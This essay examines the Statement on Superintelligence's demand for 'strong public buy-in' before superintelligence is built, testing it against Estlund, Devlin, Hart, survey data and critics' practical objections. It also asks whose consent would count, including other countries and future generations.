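The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". It therefore asks companies to wait for the public's agreement even after scientists are satisfied. The second condition would be odd if the public mattered only as a judge of danger, because scientists are better at judging danger.

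That demand can be reasonable even if unease is no evidence that creating superhuman AI is wrong. A surgeon who is sure an operation will help still needs the patient's consent. If the patient refuses because she hates hospitals, her refusal doesn't show that the operation would have gone badly, but the surgeon still isn't allowed to operate. Superhuman AI would change the lives of people who never bought it or worked on it, and they can reasonably expect a say.

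Better judgment would not by itself give developers the right to decide for everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Estlund's argument against rule by the most competent. Estlund grants that some people may be wiser than others, but argues that nobody can establish beyond reasonable doubt who they are, so the people left out could rightly object to being ruled by them. Many AI researchers seem to accept something similar. In the AAAI survey, 82% thought that general-purpose AI of roughly human ability should be under public control if private companies built it.

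Public dislike does not give a majority authority over everything. Even Devlin, in *The Enforcement of Morals* (1959), says that nine men out of ten may disapprove of what the tenth is doing "and still say that it is not their business". He thinks a collective judgment is justified only when society is affected. That requirement was the weak point in his case about homosexuality, since it is hard to see how two men in a private bedroom affected anyone else. It is much more plausible that a machine that outperformed everybody at nearly everything would affect society.

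Devlin also wanted more than a majority. He says the moral judgment of society must be one on which any twelve people drawn at random could be expected to agree after discussion. When 82% of American voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could control it, the chance that twelve random voters would all have agreed was about 9%. 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, which puts the chance of twelve agreeing at about one in two million. Discussion might change those odds, but at present the public is nowhere near condemning superhuman AI in Devlin's sense. However, Devlin meant his test for laws that send people to prison. Legislatures regulate banks and power stations with ordinary majorities, even when the public doesn't find them abhorrent.

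Hart considered another version of Devlin's view, which The Victorian Web's *Devlin's Disintegration Thesis* calls the conservative thesis. It holds that a majority may defend its moral environment from change because it values that environment, whether or not the change would make society collapse. By this argument, people could choose to keep a world in which no machine is wiser than they are, just as a town could choose to keep its old center. But white Americans could have used the same argument to keep out mixed-race couples. The argument is safer when applied to AI only because a ban would not deny anyone an equal place in society.

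Critics also have practical objections. In the blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi, one of the signers, describes an exchange with the policy writer Dean Ball. Ball argued that enforcing the prohibition would take a global body with dangerous powers, and that researchers could hardly prove a system safe without working on it. When someone compared the Statement to calls for the abolition of slavery, he granted that the comparison made some sense, and said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had said that people should never build superintelligence. He would accept a moral conviction without a plan for enforcing it, but he expected a conditional policy to be workable.

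A reader of the same post asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever had strong public support beforehand. Probably few have. IVF might not have had it before Louise Brown's birth, so a rule requiring public consent in advance could have prevented the birth that helped win people over. That is a real drawback of such a rule, but doctors could try IVF with one willing couple, while nobody knows how to try superhuman AI on only the people who have agreed to it.

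### Whose agreement would be enough

If a superhuman AI might kill everyone, a 70% vote to build it would still expose the other 30% to a risk they had refused. A vote against building it could also deprive someone with an incurable disease of her only chance of a cure. Democracies often impose risks and losses on minorities, for example when they set speed limits, but they usually require stronger reasons for worse harms. A bare majority is weak justification for either decision, and weaker for building the AI, because that might kill the people who voted against it.

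The Statement does not specify which country's public must agree. In Hardin's announcement, Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, complains that AI developers have not been "asking humanity" for permission and adds that his institute did, but it surveyed 2,000 adults, all of them American. Americans have the authority to stop American companies, but they can't consent on behalf of Kenyans, who would have to live with the same machine. Requiring every country to agree would let a single government block superhuman AI forever, while requiring agreement only from the countries able to build it would give most of humanity no say. Some form of international agreement would be fairer than either, though a government that signed it might not represent its own people.

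Future generations will live longest with the decision about whether to build superhuman AI, and nobody can ask them what they want. This gives today's public a better claim to postpone superhuman AI than to approve it. If people in 2026 refuse and their grandchildren disagree, the grandchildren can still build it, although those who died waiting for a cure will have lost their chance. The grandchildren would have no such choice if people in 2026 approved it and the result was irreversible. The argument therefore supports only a ban that later generations can lift.

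The people of a country can agree to risk their own lives, but their vote can't make it right to own someone. If a superhuman AI turned out to be someone, Ruth's narrower objection, that nobody should build a mind in order to own it, would still stand after a unanimous vote in favor.
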